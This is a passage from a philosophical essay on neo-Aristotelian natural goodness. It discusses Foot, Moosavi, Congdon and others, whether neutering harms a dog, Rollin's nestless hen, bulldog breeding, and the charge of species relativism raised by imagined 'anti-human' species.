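If evolutionary biologists decide what the human form is, the goodness in question is plainly natural, but the results may be vile. Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people value high rank too much for any kind of justice. Andreou notes that sociobiologists find a reproductive function for mothers' killing of infants of one sex as readily as for maternal love. Scott Woodcock argues that the most effective ways of keeping free-riders out of a group of altruists involve hostility to outsiders. Other scholars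 dispute some of this research, especially a claim that selection shaped men to commit rape. Moosavi doesn't think that Foot's defenders should wait for these disputes to be settled. People's belief in justice does not depend on the next study of what helped their ancestors to breed, and a theory that made it depend on such studies would misdescribe morality whatever the studies found.

Lott and John Hacker-Wright, another defender of Foot, therefore deny that biologists decide what the human form is. Human beings pursue their ends by practical reason, and no experiment shows whether a reason is a good one. A person needs practical wisdom to know what a good human life is like. This brings natural goodness back into line with ordinary moral judgement, but only because moral judgement now helps to define it. Moosavi complains that Lott has answered a question about knowledge. The critics never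 doubted that a good person could know what is good, but they asked why anyone should call it *natural*.

She suggests that Foot's claim to naturalism rests on a likeness between human beings and other living things. She restates the argument as three premises that together imply that moral norms are natural.

1. **Grounding.** The norms of natural goodness for plants and other animals are natural.
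2. **Continuity.** If those norms are natural, so are the norms of natural goodness for human beings.
3. **Normative adequacy.** Moral norms are norms of natural goodness for human beings.

The example of the seals creates a problem for the first two premises. If a male seal's norms come from the spread of genes, Grounding holds, but his norms are nothing like those of a just person, so Continuity fails. If they come from his way of life, as Lott thinks, Continuity holds, but we still have to show that animals really have such norms and that people do not merely read them into nature.

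Thompson argues that nobody can recognize a living thing without the idea of a life form. Moosavi thinks this shows only how people ordinarily think. People also ordinarily think that a moving cart needs something to keep pushing it, and Newton replaced that idea with a better one. Lott replies that biologists must begin from life forms in order to have a subject at all, but a science can later abandon its starting point. Organic chemists began by studying compounds from plants and animals, which they thought contained a vital force. After learning to make the same compounds from other materials, they redefined their subject as the chemistry of carbon. Biologists might do something similar with organisms, which Richard Dawkins already calls "survival machines" for genes in *The Selfish Gene*. Lott adds that the idea of a gene itself depends on that of a life form. Moosavi does not deny this,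 but she insists that we can find out only by looking at how biologists use the idea.

### Functions that keep an animal going

Moosavi thinks that neo-Aristotelians should look for support within biology, and in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* she finds it in the organizational account of function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) developed this account most fully in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. A living thing keeps itself alive by constantly repairing and replacing its own parts. The heart pumps blood, and the blood feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own, so the heart's work helps to explain why that heart still exists. On this account, a part's function is, roughly, what it contributes to maintaining the whole that in turn maintains the part. The function does not depend on the history of the species. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* relates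 the approach to Immanuel Kant's idea of an organism as a natural purpose.

Mossio and his colleagues define this self-maintenance purely in terms of causes, and Moosavi argues that this cannot be enough. She uses an example from the philosopher Justin Garson. A panic attack makes a person anxious about having another, so the person watches for odd sensations, and the watching helps bring on the next attack. The person also avoids places that might have shown the fear to be groundless. All these parts keep the disorder going, but no doctor would say that they have functions, because the disorder has no good for them to serve. Peter McLaughlin concludes that anyone who explains organs by their functions must accept that organisms have a welfare of their own, which he calls the "metaphysical price" of such explanations.

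That welfare includes more than staying alive. A heart that beats irregularly may keep its owner alive, yet it is working badly. Even if we explain this by saying that it narrows the range of conditions the person can survive, we need to know what range to expect for that kind of creature, since nobody thinks a human being is defective for being unable to breathe under water, or a sloth for being unable to run like a deer. Moosavi's best example is Laron syndrome, in which the body does not respond to growth hormone. People with the condition are very short and prone to several illnesses, but they have a normal lifespan and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still regard the unresponsive receptors as malfunctioning and, on Moosavi's account, they do so because growing is part of doing well as a human being. Biologists who ascribe functions of this sort already rely on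 an idea of flourishing that varies with the kind of creature.

The example of growth hormone receptors is less decisive than Moosavi suggests, because FitzPatrick can explain it too. The receptors spread because they responded to the hormone, so one that does not respond is defective by his standard as well. The irregular heart and the panic attacks do not clearly separate the two accounts either. Moosavi also says that organizational functions cover only self-maintenance, which is one part of flourishing. A male seal's fighting does not maintain him, so the behaviour that started the dispute falls outside her account. She does show that "function" has a respectable use in physiology that does not refer to the spread of genes. This gives Grounding some support, but less than Foot's full picture requires.

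On her view, physiologists may need the idea of flourishing without being able to say everything it includes, and for human beings it includes reasoning well about what to do. Biology therefore supplies the general idea, but people still have to work out what justice requires through moral reflection. When Moosavi says that violence and deceit would not have organizational functions in human beings, she is assuming, with Foot, that human flourishing requires virtue, rather than deriving that claim from physiology.

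### Facts and definitions

FitzPatrick and Lott could agree on everything they observed about an animal and still disagree about what to call a function. Philosophers of biology have long used the word in more than one way, as *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains. On the causal-role account, a function is whatever a part does within a complex system. On the selected-effects account, which is close to FitzPatrick's, it is what selection favoured the part for doing. Millum, in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, argues that Foot's judgements need an evolutionary account. Hacker-Wright replies that a word can mean different things in different inquiries. That seems right, at least about the word, since a physiologist who asks what the spleen does and a biologist who asks why animals have spleens can both talk sensibly about its function.

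Land recognizes that this does not settle the matter. If the two uses of the word give different standards for the same seal, we still have to determine which standard to use in judging how good a seal he is. Neither finding more fossils nor deciding how to use the word would answer that question.

Other parts of the dispute do depend on evidence. Biologists can find out whether fighting raises a male seal's breeding success, and whether the evidence supports the proposed evolutionary explanations of infanticide. The gene-centred picture of evolution is also partly a scientific claim. Moosavi points out that research on how embryos develop, and on inheritance that does not depend on changes in DNA, has challenged it. Some biologists and philosophers now give the whole organism, with its ability to adjust as it grows, a central role in evolution. Their view would suit Foot better than Dawkins's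 does, but they may mean something different by "organism" from what Thompson means. Moosavi takes up that question in a separate paper, *Is the Neo-Aristotelian Concept of Organism Presupposed in Biology?*

Moosavi thinks that if the science contradicted Foot, people would have no reason to revise their view of justice, but they would have reason to doubt that a just person is good in the same way as a sturdy oak. Naturalism about ethics would fail, which need not trouble those who never wanted ethics to be part of nature.

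### A nature with a history

Even if species have ends, those ends will change as species do. Dogs descend from wolves but digest starch much better, probably because their ancestors lived on the leftovers of farming people. So a starchy diet that suits a dog would be poor for a wolf. The dog's needs are a product of history, but it is still true that the food suits the dog. *Changing Our Nature* (Congdon 2023) defends a similar view of morality, that it has a history and moral claims can still be true.

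His target is the "immutability thesis", the assumption that any objective basis for morality can never change. Sophocles' Antigone defies the king by appealing to divine laws that have no beginning. Kant put the unchanging basis in reason, which he thought binds every rational being at every time. Sceptics often share the assumption. Bernard Williams doubted that human beings could have a nature that "timelessly demanded a life of a particular kind", and so doubted that human nature could support ethics.

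Congdon replies that a judgement about a living thing concerns its life form as it is at the time. Someone who says that an owl's eyes are working well need not think that owls have always existed. Foot wrote that natural-history judgements are true of a species at a particular period, and that they are possible only because species are relatively stable. Hursthouse allowed that the members of a species might develop a new way of living and so change their nature.

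Promising shows how this would work in ethics. Foot remarks that things would be different if people could control each other's future actions with a device that worked on the mind. People lack this power, just as wolves lack the tiger's ability to hunt alone. Breaking a promise is therefore wrong because of facts about human beings that took a long time to develop and that nobody chose. Congdon calls a moral ground objective if it constrains people whether they like it or not. He writes, "Though dependent upon us, ethical grounds are not up to us". On this view, moral claims can still be universal, but they apply to everyone who shares the human life form, whereas Kant thought they applied to every rational being.

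Hacker-Wright thinks that this leaves too little fixed, so he looks for an "invariant core" of human nature. People cannot help thinking of themselves as agents who act for reasons. To become such an agent, a child has to acquire foresight, a sense of competence and a sense that its aims are worth having. Adults can only give a child these things if they are patient, willing to take risks for it and able to restrain their own desires, so human beings will always need some of the virtues. Congdon answers that people judge what a decent upbringing is by what their own upbringing taught them, and that these standards have a history too. This shows that our knowledge of the core has a history, but not that the core itself changes, since human children are helpless for a long time whatever the local customs.

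The more original part of Congdon's proposal concerns language, and he takes its main idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Describing a table doesn't change it, but when someone realizes that a vague feeling is jealousy, finding the right word may change the feeling itself. Taylor calls this articulation. People can still be wrong about what they feel, as when someone who is jealous denies it. Congdon thinks that some facts about human life are like the table. Gut microbes, for example, worked the same way before scientists named them. Other facts are like the feeling, because being open to humiliation or capable of friendship depends on emotions that words help to shape.

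Congdon applies this to the long struggle against the oppression of women. Michele Moody-Adams holds that people could always have used ideas such as justice and equality to condemn it, but failed to do so. Robert Pippin finds it implausible that a moral fact lay hidden for thousands of years until someone discovered it. Congdon agrees with Moody-Adams that the reasons against the oppression are at least as old as the oppression. But he thinks that terms such as "sexual harassment", and new ways of understanding care and marriage, also changed what people could experience and opened ways of living well that had not existed before.

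Congdon makes a good case that a basis for ethics can be objective without being eternal. He says less about how to tell whether a life form is developing or going wrong. If a society learned to take pleasure in cruelty and described it in admiring terms, its members might claim to have articulated a new form of human flourishing. Congdon would answer that any such articulation must still fit what human beings need in order to survive and flourish. This is a constraint if those needs change much more slowly than the way people describe them, as the needs for food, trust and care in childhood seem to. But it would not rule out cruelty if human needs had changed to include it.

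## Whether a dog's good depends on its kind or on the individual dog

Suppose a vet neuters a male puppy. As an adult, the dog eats well, plays and takes no interest in bitches. Aristotle and Foot both count reproduction among the ends of animals, so they seem committed to saying that he has lost a good that belongs to dogs. But he shows no sign of missing it, and if a dog's good depends on what the dog feels and wants, he may have lost nothing. Chocolate does not raise this difficulty, because it is bad for dogs as a kind and also makes the individual dog sick.

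### What neutering changes

Vets neuter a dog by removing its testicles or ovaries, which produce most of its sex hormones. According to *Safety and dosing of testosterone for hormone restoration in neutered dogs*, males often roam less, mark less with urine and show less interest in mating afterwards, though researchers have also reported more fear, anxiety and aggression. Neutering therefore changes a dog's desires as well as his ability to reproduce.

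Neutering may also damage a dog's health, which matters on any theory of a dog's good. Low (2025), in *Cumulative gonadal hormone exposure is nonlinearly associated with risk of canine cranial*, studied disease of the cranial cruciate ligament, which steadies the knee, in 20,590 dogs seen at a veterinary teaching hospital in California between 1988 and 2023. Neutered females had about three times the odds of the disease that intact females had (odds ratio 3.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.17 to 4.23), and neutered males had about twice the odds of intact males (1.93, 1.45 to 2.57). The disease was uncommon in every group. The ratios correspond to roughly 3.3 per cent of neutered females against 1.1 per cent of intact ones, and 2.5 per cent of neutered males against 1.3 per cent of intact ones.

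Low then treated the time each dog had lived with its sex hormones as a continuous variable, adjusting for breed and for hip and elbow disease. The risk was highest in the dogs with the shortest exposure and fell steeply with longer exposure, up to about 2.9 years in females and 2.2 years in males. One possible reason is that sex hormones help close the growth plates of the bones, so early neutering may alter the angle of the shin bone at the knee.

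These figures do not prove that neutering damages knees. Owners decided whether to neuter, and those who did may also have been readier to pay for a diagnosis. Neutered dogs also tend to live longer, which gives the disease more time to appear. In 141 of the 448 cases, the dog had not been neutered before the diagnosis, and Low suspects that vets neutered some dogs during the knee operation for convenience. *The association between gonadectomy and timing of gonadectomy*, a meta-analysis of data from over 1.8 million dogs, also found higher odds in both sexes, but every study in it was observational, so pooling them does not remove the problem. In *Later-age neutering causes lower risk of early‐onset urinary incontinence than early neutering*, Pegram, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2024) went further by using clinical records to imitate a randomised trial, and concluded that bitches neutered later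 are less likely to become incontinent early in life.

Other evidence favours the operation. In *Reproductive Capability Is Associated with Lifespan and Cause of Death*, an analysis of 70,574 dogs that had died, sterilized dogs lived 9.4 years on average and intact dogs 7.9. Some of that gap may reflect differences in how owners cared for their dogs. In *Inconvenient Desires* (2012), Palmer, Corr and Sandøe weighed such findings and thought that for male dogs kept under control, the added risk of serious disease may well outweigh the benefits. They concluded that these dogs' own welfare does not justify neutering them routinely.

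Better trials could settle how neutering affects knees and lifespans, but not whether a dog with sound knees and a long life is missing something because he cannot breed. Suppose, then, that the contented dog is as healthy as he would have been if he had not been neutered.

### The kind as the standard

A debate about improving human beings by technology offers a strong case for saying that he has lost something. In *Is there a role for ‘human nature’ in debates about human enhancement?*, Groll and Lott attack what they call the Inert View, on which the mere fact that a trait belongs to a creature's nature is no reason to keep it. Allen Buchanan, a leading defender of that view, thinks human nature contains both good and bad. He argues that if evolution has made people suspicious of strangers, making them less suspicious might mean fewer wars. He compares our nature to a painter's canvas.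 The canvas limits what the painter can do, but a painter who can get a different one may have reason to switch.

Buchanan defines human nature as, roughly, a set of traits that most mature human beings have, that upbringing can hardly remove, and that help to explain how people behave. Groll and Lott ask how he can tell who is mature. He can't go by age, since a stunted animal may outlive its healthy relatives. He can't go by the usual course of development either, since a whole species could be stunted. Birds around Chernobyl have smaller brains than birds elsewhere, and they would still be stunted if the same radiation covered the whole earth. So anyone who collects statistics about a species already relies on an idea of its life form. Groll and Lott claim that whatever belongs to the human form is part of what is good for human beings, which gives people a reason to preserve it, though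 other reasons may outweigh that one.

By the same reasoning, if breeding belongs to the dog's life form, neutering the puppy deprived it of a good, and the vet had a reason not to do it. The vet may still have done nothing wrong, since the prospect of unwanted litters may have been a better reason to go ahead. Groll and Lott do not oppose changing a creature's nature as such, and they think their view gives modest support to enhancement.

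The point about maturity shows that we need the idea of a life form to describe an animal's growth. It does not by itself show that everything in that life form benefits the animal, and reproduction is again the hardest case.

A defender of neutering might also say that we have misdescribed the standard for dogs. Worker bees do not normally breed, and nobody calls them defective, because their work sustains the hive. Neutered pets also sustain their kind, in a way, since people keep breeding dogs because they enjoy living with them. But a worker bee becomes a worker by its own development, given the food that other bees bring it, whereas a neutered dog would have become fertile if the vet had left him alone. Aristotle counts a change as natural when its source is inside the creature, so the dog's infertility comes from the vet's skill and not from his nature.

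Martha Nussbaum uses the species as a standard for politics. Her *Justice for Animals* (2022) extends the capabilities approach, which she had developed for human beings, to other animals. On this approach, justice requires that individuals have real opportunities to do what is central to their form of life. For a dog, this includes moving about freely, playing and having company. The species helps determine which opportunities matter, but the claim to them belongs to the individual animal, and only animals that can feel and strive for things have such claims.

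Nussbaum speaks of opportunities because a creature can have one without using it. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could eat. Similarly, an intact dog that never mates is still able to, and a neutered dog is not. But Nussbaum does not think everything a species does by nature deserves protection, so she needs some further reason to count breeding among the opportunities that matter to dogs. If the reason is that dogs strive to breed, it applies fully to an adult male that scratches at the door when a neighbour's bitch is in heat. It applies less clearly to a dog neutered before he felt the urge.

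A neutered dog's social life is largely intact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), dogs are among the animals that comfort companions in distress. Some researchers think dogs object when another dog gets a better reward for the same task, though others explain the behaviour differently. A theory that makes company central to a dog's life can therefore treat the neutered dog as having lost one good among many.

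### The creature's own point of view

Christine Korsgaard holds that nothing can be good without being good for someone, and in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she explains who that someone has to be. She distinguishes two senses of "good". In the functional sense, something is good for a thing if it helps that thing work well, as oil is good for an engine and water for an oak. Animals also have what she calls a final good. An animal perceives some things as attractive and others as threatening, and it acts on those perceptions to get what it needs. Its own condition matters to it, so things can go well or badly from its own point of view. An oak in a drought is in poor condition, but it has no point of view from which that condition could matter to it.

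On Korsgaard's view, an animal can like something that is bad for it. A dog likes chocolate, but the illness that follows is bad from the dog's own point of view, because he will feel it and try to escape it. She also does not reduce an animal's good to pleasant feelings, since an animal's wants are part of how a creature with its nature maintains itself. The kind therefore still matters in her account, but it matters through the animals that experience its way of life.

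Her account could support either answer about the neutered dog. Mating is part of how dogs function and would have mattered to this dog, so perhaps the vet removed something good for him before he could want it. Or perhaps his point of view is just the one he has, which does not include an interest in mating, and then his infertility is bad for nobody. The second answer fits better with the thought that every good must be good for someone. But it also seems to imply that taking something from a creature is no loss to it if we also remove its desire for that thing.

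Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) includes a human version of the problem. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a carer easily satisfies his few remaining desires. Most people think something terrible has happened to this man, though he doesn't mind. A theory based on desires can explain this by pointing to the plans and attachments that the injury destroyed. To the extent that a dog has anything like plans, the explanation also covers an adult dog whose urges the vet removes, but it does not cover the puppy.

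### Rollin and the hen that does not want to nest

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin brought Aristotle's word *telos* into debates about farm animals. For Rollin, an animal's telos is its nature, "the pigness of the pig, the dogness of the dog", which has a genetic basis and determines how the animal lives. Social animals need company, and animals built to run need to run. He therefore argued that farmers and laboratories should not only spare animals pain but also let them live in a way that suits their natures. On this view, a hen in a bare cage lives badly even if nobody hurts her, because she has a strong drive to build a nest and nothing to build it with.

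Rollin asked whether farmers might meet this demand by changing the hen instead of the cage. He imagined geneticists removing the genes behind the nesting drive to create a hen that was satisfied to lay her egg in a cage. Rollin saw nothing wrong with this, and thought it would be a duty if it were the only realistic way to reduce the hens' suffering. "Telos is not sacred," he wrote; "what is sacred are the interests that follow from it". People had a duty to provide the original hen with a nest because she had an interest in nesting, but the new hen has no such interest to frustrate.

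Hauskeller, in *Telos*, replies that Rollin has borrowed Aristotle's word without his theory. If telos were the basis of the argument, Rollin would say that animals built to run are *meant* to run, whether or not they want to. Instead he uses the animal's nature as a guide to what will make it suffer, and disregards it when there is no suffering. Hauskeller argues that, for Aristotle, a creature's good does not depend on what it experiences. Flying is good for birds, so being unable to fly is bad even for a bird that does not mind.

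The British government's Banner committee took a similar view in its 1995 report on new ways of breeding farm animals. It objected to the idea of engineering pigs to be less sentient and responsive so that they would move less and fatten faster. The pigs would presumably not have suffered from the change, but the committee thought it could be seen as an attack on their "essential nature". Hauskeller points out that the committee gave no general test for recognizing such a nature. Michael W. Fox, an American critic of genetic engineering, went further and called an animal's telos inviolable. He held that telos belongs to the species as well as the individual and includes the environment in which the animal can develop, so redesigning the hen to suit the cage ignores part of the hen's telos. Maxine Singer, a biochemist on the committee that reviewed genetic engineering for the US National Institutes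 of Health, responded to this kind of claim that the only known telos of a species is extinction.

Singer's remark counts against purposes that belong to a species as a whole, which Fox's position seems to require, because a species cannot be better or worse off in the way a hen can. The remark has less force against Foot or Lott, who discuss what individual hens need to live as hens do.

But Foot and Lott have to say what kind of bird the altered hen is. If she is a hen, she is defective, like a hen with a deformed wing, however content she is. If she is the first of a new kind, she has everything her kind requires. If farmers bred the altered hens for a hundred generations, a naturalist might class them as a new species, as Thompson's expert did with the umbrella jelly. The objection to altering the first hens would then disappear, though no later hen was better off than they were. The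 kind-based view is useful for judging a creature against its form, but less helpful for deciding which forms should exist.

Rollin's position is harder to accept when applied to people engineered to have very limited minds, who are happy with dull work and want nothing else. Hauskeller observes that we pity a person who leads a life of trivial pursuits, and sometimes pity him more because he doesn't mind. That pity is good evidence that human beings do not judge their own lives by contentment alone. It is weaker evidence about hens, because a hen that never wants a nest has lost an activity, whereas the engineered people would have lost the ability to ask whether their lives were worth living.

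### The bulldog that could not have been healthy

The altered hen is content, but many bulldogs have trouble breathing because breeders have selected them for flat faces, which can obstruct the airway. RSPCA Australia, an animal welfare charity, cites a 2016 study in which researchers measured the breathing of dogs in a closed chamber. Of the 60 bulldogs that British owners and breeders volunteered, 40 per cent had one of the two more severe grades of obstruction. None of the 28 longer-nosed dogs used for comparison had any obstruction. The volunteered bulldogs may not be typical, but they were pets and had not already been referred for treatment.

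All the theories agree that struggling for breath is bad for a dog, but they disagree about whether anyone has harmed the bulldog. *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* (Palmer, 2012) describes a bitch from a line of champions. She will probably have trouble with her hips, skin and eyes, may struggle to breathe, and would probably need a Caesarean if her owner bred from her. Studies estimate the life expectancy of such dogs at 4.6 to 6.7 years. But she has a loving home and prompt veterinary care, so her life is worth living. Harming a creature is usually understood as making it worse off than it would otherwise have been, but if the breeder had chosen healthier parents, a different puppy would have been born and this one would never have existed.

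Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the case of human beings. Palmer imagines a breeder who sells dogs that die of an untreatable disease at about two years old to parents whose children soon tire of pets. Each dog has a short, happy life and would not have had a longer one. If only harm to individuals can make breeding wrong, this breeder has done nothing wrong. Palmer finds that hard to believe and lists several possible solutions, though she thinks none of them deals with every case. One is to say that breeders can harm a dog without making it worse off than it would have been.

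The standard of the kind helps make this idea specific. A dog that cannot run without gasping, or that dies at two, lacks part of what belongs to a dog's life, whatever the alternative was for that particular dog. The neutered dog does not raise Palmer's problem, because he already existed when the vet operated and could have kept his fertility.

The appeal to kinds works only if the relevant kind is dog, not bulldog. If each breed had its own life form, a bulldog that breathed badly might be a sound bulldog. But a defect does not become healthy by becoming common, as the Chernobyl birds illustrate. Laboured breathing also plays no part in anything bulldogs do to live, whereas fighting is part of how male elephant seals live.

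Rollin could reach the same verdict about bulldogs without appealing to kinds. He proposed that genetically engineered animals should be no worse off than the stock they came from. This rule compares two groups of animals, so it applies even though no individual could have been in both. Under this rule, it is wrong to breed dogs that struggle to breathe but acceptable to create the hen that does not want to nest. The standard of the kind counts against both, at least until the new hens become a kind of their own.

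### McMahan's chimpanzee

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a chimpanzee that receives gene therapy in infancy and grows up with mental abilities like those of a human child. Brain damage then reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. Measured against its species, it is doing perfectly well, but it has plainly suffered a misfortune. McMahan concludes that we should judge how fortunate a creature is by comparing its life with what its own mental capacities and potential make possible, rather than with what its species can usually do.

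The chimpanzee example shows that a creature's kind does not fix everything that is good for it. Groll and Lott could agree that the chimpanzee has lost a good that does not belong to its form, because they claim only that whatever belongs to the human form is good for human beings. The neutered dog tests the view they do defend, because he lacks something that belongs to his form.

McMahan's approach would probably count the neutered dog's loss as real but small. The dog's mind works much as it did, so the size of the loss depends on how much mating and any contact with his puppies would have added to his life. For most male dogs, which do little to raise their young, that may not be very much. A spayed bitch that would have spent weeks nursing and guarding a litter may have lost more. The altered hen has lost nothing, unless she once had the potential that the genetic change removed.

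The difficulty for McMahan arises with a child born with a severe cognitive disability, who may never have had the potential for more than she can do. Judged by her own capacities, she is no more unfortunate than an animal with similar ones. Nussbaum rejects this conclusion. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she discusses Sesha, the severely disabled daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. A chimpanzee with comparable abilities can live fully among other chimpanzees, but Sesha has to live among human beings, where speech and shared plans matter, so she needs help that the chimpanzee does not. This is a good practical reason to consider a creature's kind, because a creature usually depends on others of its kind for company and care. But it does not show that the disability would be a misfortune for someone who did not need that company.

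The same disagreement arises over law. Fasel (2025), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, argues that animals should have legal rights based on their species, not their individual abilities. He warns that tying rights to abilities would threaten the equality of human beings, especially vulnerable people. This is a strong argument about how to write laws. But legislators often need rules that do not require examining each individual, and such a rule can be wise even if each individual's good depends on its own capacities.

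### Comparing a dog's loss with a person's

Suppose a doctor sterilizes a healthy woman against her will. Almost everyone thinks this is far worse than neutering a puppy, partly because it violates her rights. But her loss also seems greater than the puppy's, and the question is why.

If a creature's good is success by the standard of its kind, then when a woman and a dog each lose the power to reproduce, neither standard ranks one loss above the other. A defender of this view can reply that the losses differ, because human parents choose to have children, bring them up and often stay close to them for life. This explains what the woman has lost and the dog has not, but calling her loss greater requires a measure that applies to both. Aristotle's ranking of kinds by their likeness to god would supply one, though few of his modern followers accept it.

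Korsgaard thinks much of the demand for such a measure is confused. If everything important is important to someone, the woman's loss matters to her and the dog's matters to the dog, and there is no one else for whom one loss is simply greater. McMahan can compare the losses more easily, because he thinks the badness of death depends on how much good a creature would have had and on how strongly its mind connects its present to its future. A person's memories, plans and relationships usually make that connection stronger than a dog's. He can reason similarly about other losses, since the woman may have imagined her children for years.

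Some comparisons between kinds seem easy. A dog with a broken leg is suffering more than a person with a stubbed toe. Both can feel pain, and we can roughly judge how strong other animals' pain is and how long it lasts. It is much harder to compare goods that only one of the two can have, such as tracking a hare by scent and reading a novel.

People may be able to decide whom to help without settling whose loss is greater. In "Humanism" (2018), Kieran Setiya argues that human beings have a reason to care about one another that they do not have to care about other animals, and that this holds equally for people born with severe cognitive disabilities. So a rescuer who could save either a stranger or a dog from a fire might have good reason to save the stranger, even if the two deaths could not be compared on a common scale. But the rescuer would have that reason because they are human, and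 another rational species might have as good a reason to save its own members.

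## The charge of relativism and the imagined vicious species

The view that each kind of creature sets its own standard seems to allow for a rational species with good reason to murder, and critics conclude that the view makes right and wrong relative. Few people would be alarmed if another rational species merely had good reason to rescue its own members before us.

### The argument

The 2011 blog post *Aristotelian Relativism* puts the objection most plainly. It starts from the claim that torturing small children for fun is always wrong, which seems true however the world might have turned out. But natural selection, which produced human beings, might instead have produced "anti-humans" whose natural ends are the inverse of ours, and who would fulfil them by murder, rape and genocide rather than, as we do, by protecting others. What is good or bad would then depend on whether one is a human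 or an anti-human.

With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. What is good for a creature depends on the natural ends of its kind.
2. No standard apart from those ends applies to what a rational creature does. It acts well if it acts as a good member of its kind would.
3. Evolution could have produced a rational kind whose members fulfil their natural ends by murder and torture.
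4. Members of that kind would therefore act well when they murdered and tortured.
5. We could imagine a kind to suit any other act, so no act is wrong for every possible rational being.
6. But some acts, such as torturing a child for fun, are wrong for every possible rational being.
7. So at least one of claims 1, 2 and 3 is false.

Steps 1 to 5 lead to relativism, and step 6 turns that result into an objection. The blogger's opening claim is only about people, so it is narrower than step 6. An Aristotelian can agree that torturing children is wrong for every human being, in any circumstances they could face, without saying anything about anti-humans. The critic needs the wider claim that it is wrong for all rational beings, which many people find just as obvious but which is harder to support.

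The blogger's version of step 3 is also stronger than it needs to be. Creatures whose ends were all the inverse of ours would avoid food, neglect their young and leave no descendants. Bob Ross (2024), in *Devil Species Rejoinder to Aristotelian Ethics*, a thread on an online philosophy forum, imagines a rational "devil species" whose nature is opposed to justice and altruism, and asks whether a good member of it would have to be unjust and egoistic. Another contributor wondered how a species could survive if it preferred sickness to health. Bob Ross answered that the devils seek their own well-being, as we do, but get it through the suffering of other species. This creature is more credible, and a third contributor remarked that Bob Ross was describing humanity. It is better to suppose that the devils also murder one another, which keeps the objection clear of disputes about animal farming.

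Charles Darwin had described something like this in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that a social animal that became as intelligent as we are would not necessarily acquire our moral sense. If people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Such creatures could survive, as bees do. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that a superior bee would look for a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin doubted this, since many human societies had limited their populations by killing infant girls.

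Darwin's claim is weaker than step 4, because it concerns what these people would *think* right. Someone who feels bound to kill his brother may be mistaken. To conclude that the killing would be good, we have to add that their natural ends settle how they should act, which is what steps 1 and 2 claim. If these people are ordinary human beings who live like bees because of a very strange upbringing, Foot can say that the upbringing has damaged them. They would be another kind of creature only if their nature had changed as well.

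### Relative to what?

Harman distinguishes three views called moral relativism, and the charge against Aristotle concerns only one of them. According to meta-ethical relativism, two conflicting judgements about the same case can both be right. An Aristotelian need not accept this. If a human being tortures a child, anyone who calls the act good is mistaken, including any anti-humans watching. Moral judgement relativism holds that moral judgements tacitly refer to the speaker, or to some group or set of standards, much as "tall" refers to a comparison class. On the kind-relative view, "good" also refers to something unstated, but this is the kind of creature that acts, whoever is speaking.

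That leaves normative moral relativism, which is about agents. Harman's definition requires that one agent be subject to a demand that does not apply to another, although both are subject to some moral demands, and that no more basic moral demand on both explain the difference. If Jack has borrowed ten dollars and Mary has borrowed nothing, only Jack must repay ten dollars. This is not relativism, because both are subject to the demand that people pay their debts, which explains the difference.

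An Aristotelian could try to use the last clause to answer the charge. Perhaps human beings and anti-humans are both subject to one basic demand, to live well as the kind of creature they are, and differ only as Jack and Mary do. This is unlikely to satisfy a critic, since a demand that asks for kindness from one creature and torture from another settles nothing until we know which creature we are dealing with. Discussing a similar move, Harman allows that some general principle must explain why two people are subject to different moral demands, but denies that the principle has to be a moral demand itself. The same seems true of the principle that each creature should live well as its kind. The charge is therefore one of relativism about agents, in which moral demands vary with species instead of, as is more usual, with culture or personal conviction.

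Suppose a human couple adopt a baby anti-human and raise it to be gentle, while anti-humans raise a human girl to enjoy torture. On the kind-relative view, the gentle anti-human is a poor specimen of its kind, and the girl does wrong when she tortures, even though everyone she knows praises her for it and she is sure they are right. Both judgments would stay the same if the culture or the opinions changed.

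Some defenders present this as an advantage. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons invented Moral Twin Earth, a planet whose people use "good" and "right" to guide their actions as we do, although different natural facts govern how they apply the words. We would naturally say that they disagree with us about morality. But if the words stood for whatever natural facts governed their use, the two peoples would be talking past each other. Christopher Freiman, in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, replies on behalf of Aristotelians that a morally good human being is good *as a human being*. Human nature, not the way people talk, then determines what is morally good, and moral facts cannot differ between two worlds unless the relevant natural facts do. This reply works if the Twin Earthers share our nature, but it does not answer the objection about anti-humans, because the natural facts about them do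 differ.

### Why lions do not raise the same worry

When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs of the males he has driven out, so their mothers are ready to mate again sooner. The killing serves his natural ends. The blogger points out that although slaughter, cannibalism and forced sex among animals may disturb us, we already admit that some animals flourish by them, and hardly anyone feels that morality is at stake.

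The lion and the anti-human differ in what follows from saying that the killing is good for the killer. The victims do not explain the difference, since a lion cub loses its life just as an anti-human's victim does. A lion does not deliberate. Nobody can ask him for his reasons or offer him better ones, so nobody thinks he ought to have spared the cubs. Saying that the killing is good for him therefore does not conflict with any claim about what he ought to do.

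An anti-human can understand that the child is in pain, hear our objections and deliberate about whether to stop. If reasoning well is only a matter of meeting the standard of one's kind, as Foot's comparison with sight suggests, an anti-human that listens to us and carries on may have reasoned perfectly. Foot wanted to be able to say that the Nazis were wrong, whatever they felt about it, and she could say so because the Nazis were human. Against anti-humans, on this account, we would be like villagers facing a man-eating tiger, with every reason to stop them but no basis for accusing them of wrongdoing.

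### Cheats and cooperators

The argument would not need an invented species if there were more than one sound type of human being. A cheat and a cooperator might then each have a good of their own, and the good would be relative even within our species. MacIntyre's promise-breakers are the obvious candidates for a second type. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, reports MacIntyre's view that they might be a lasting part of the human population.

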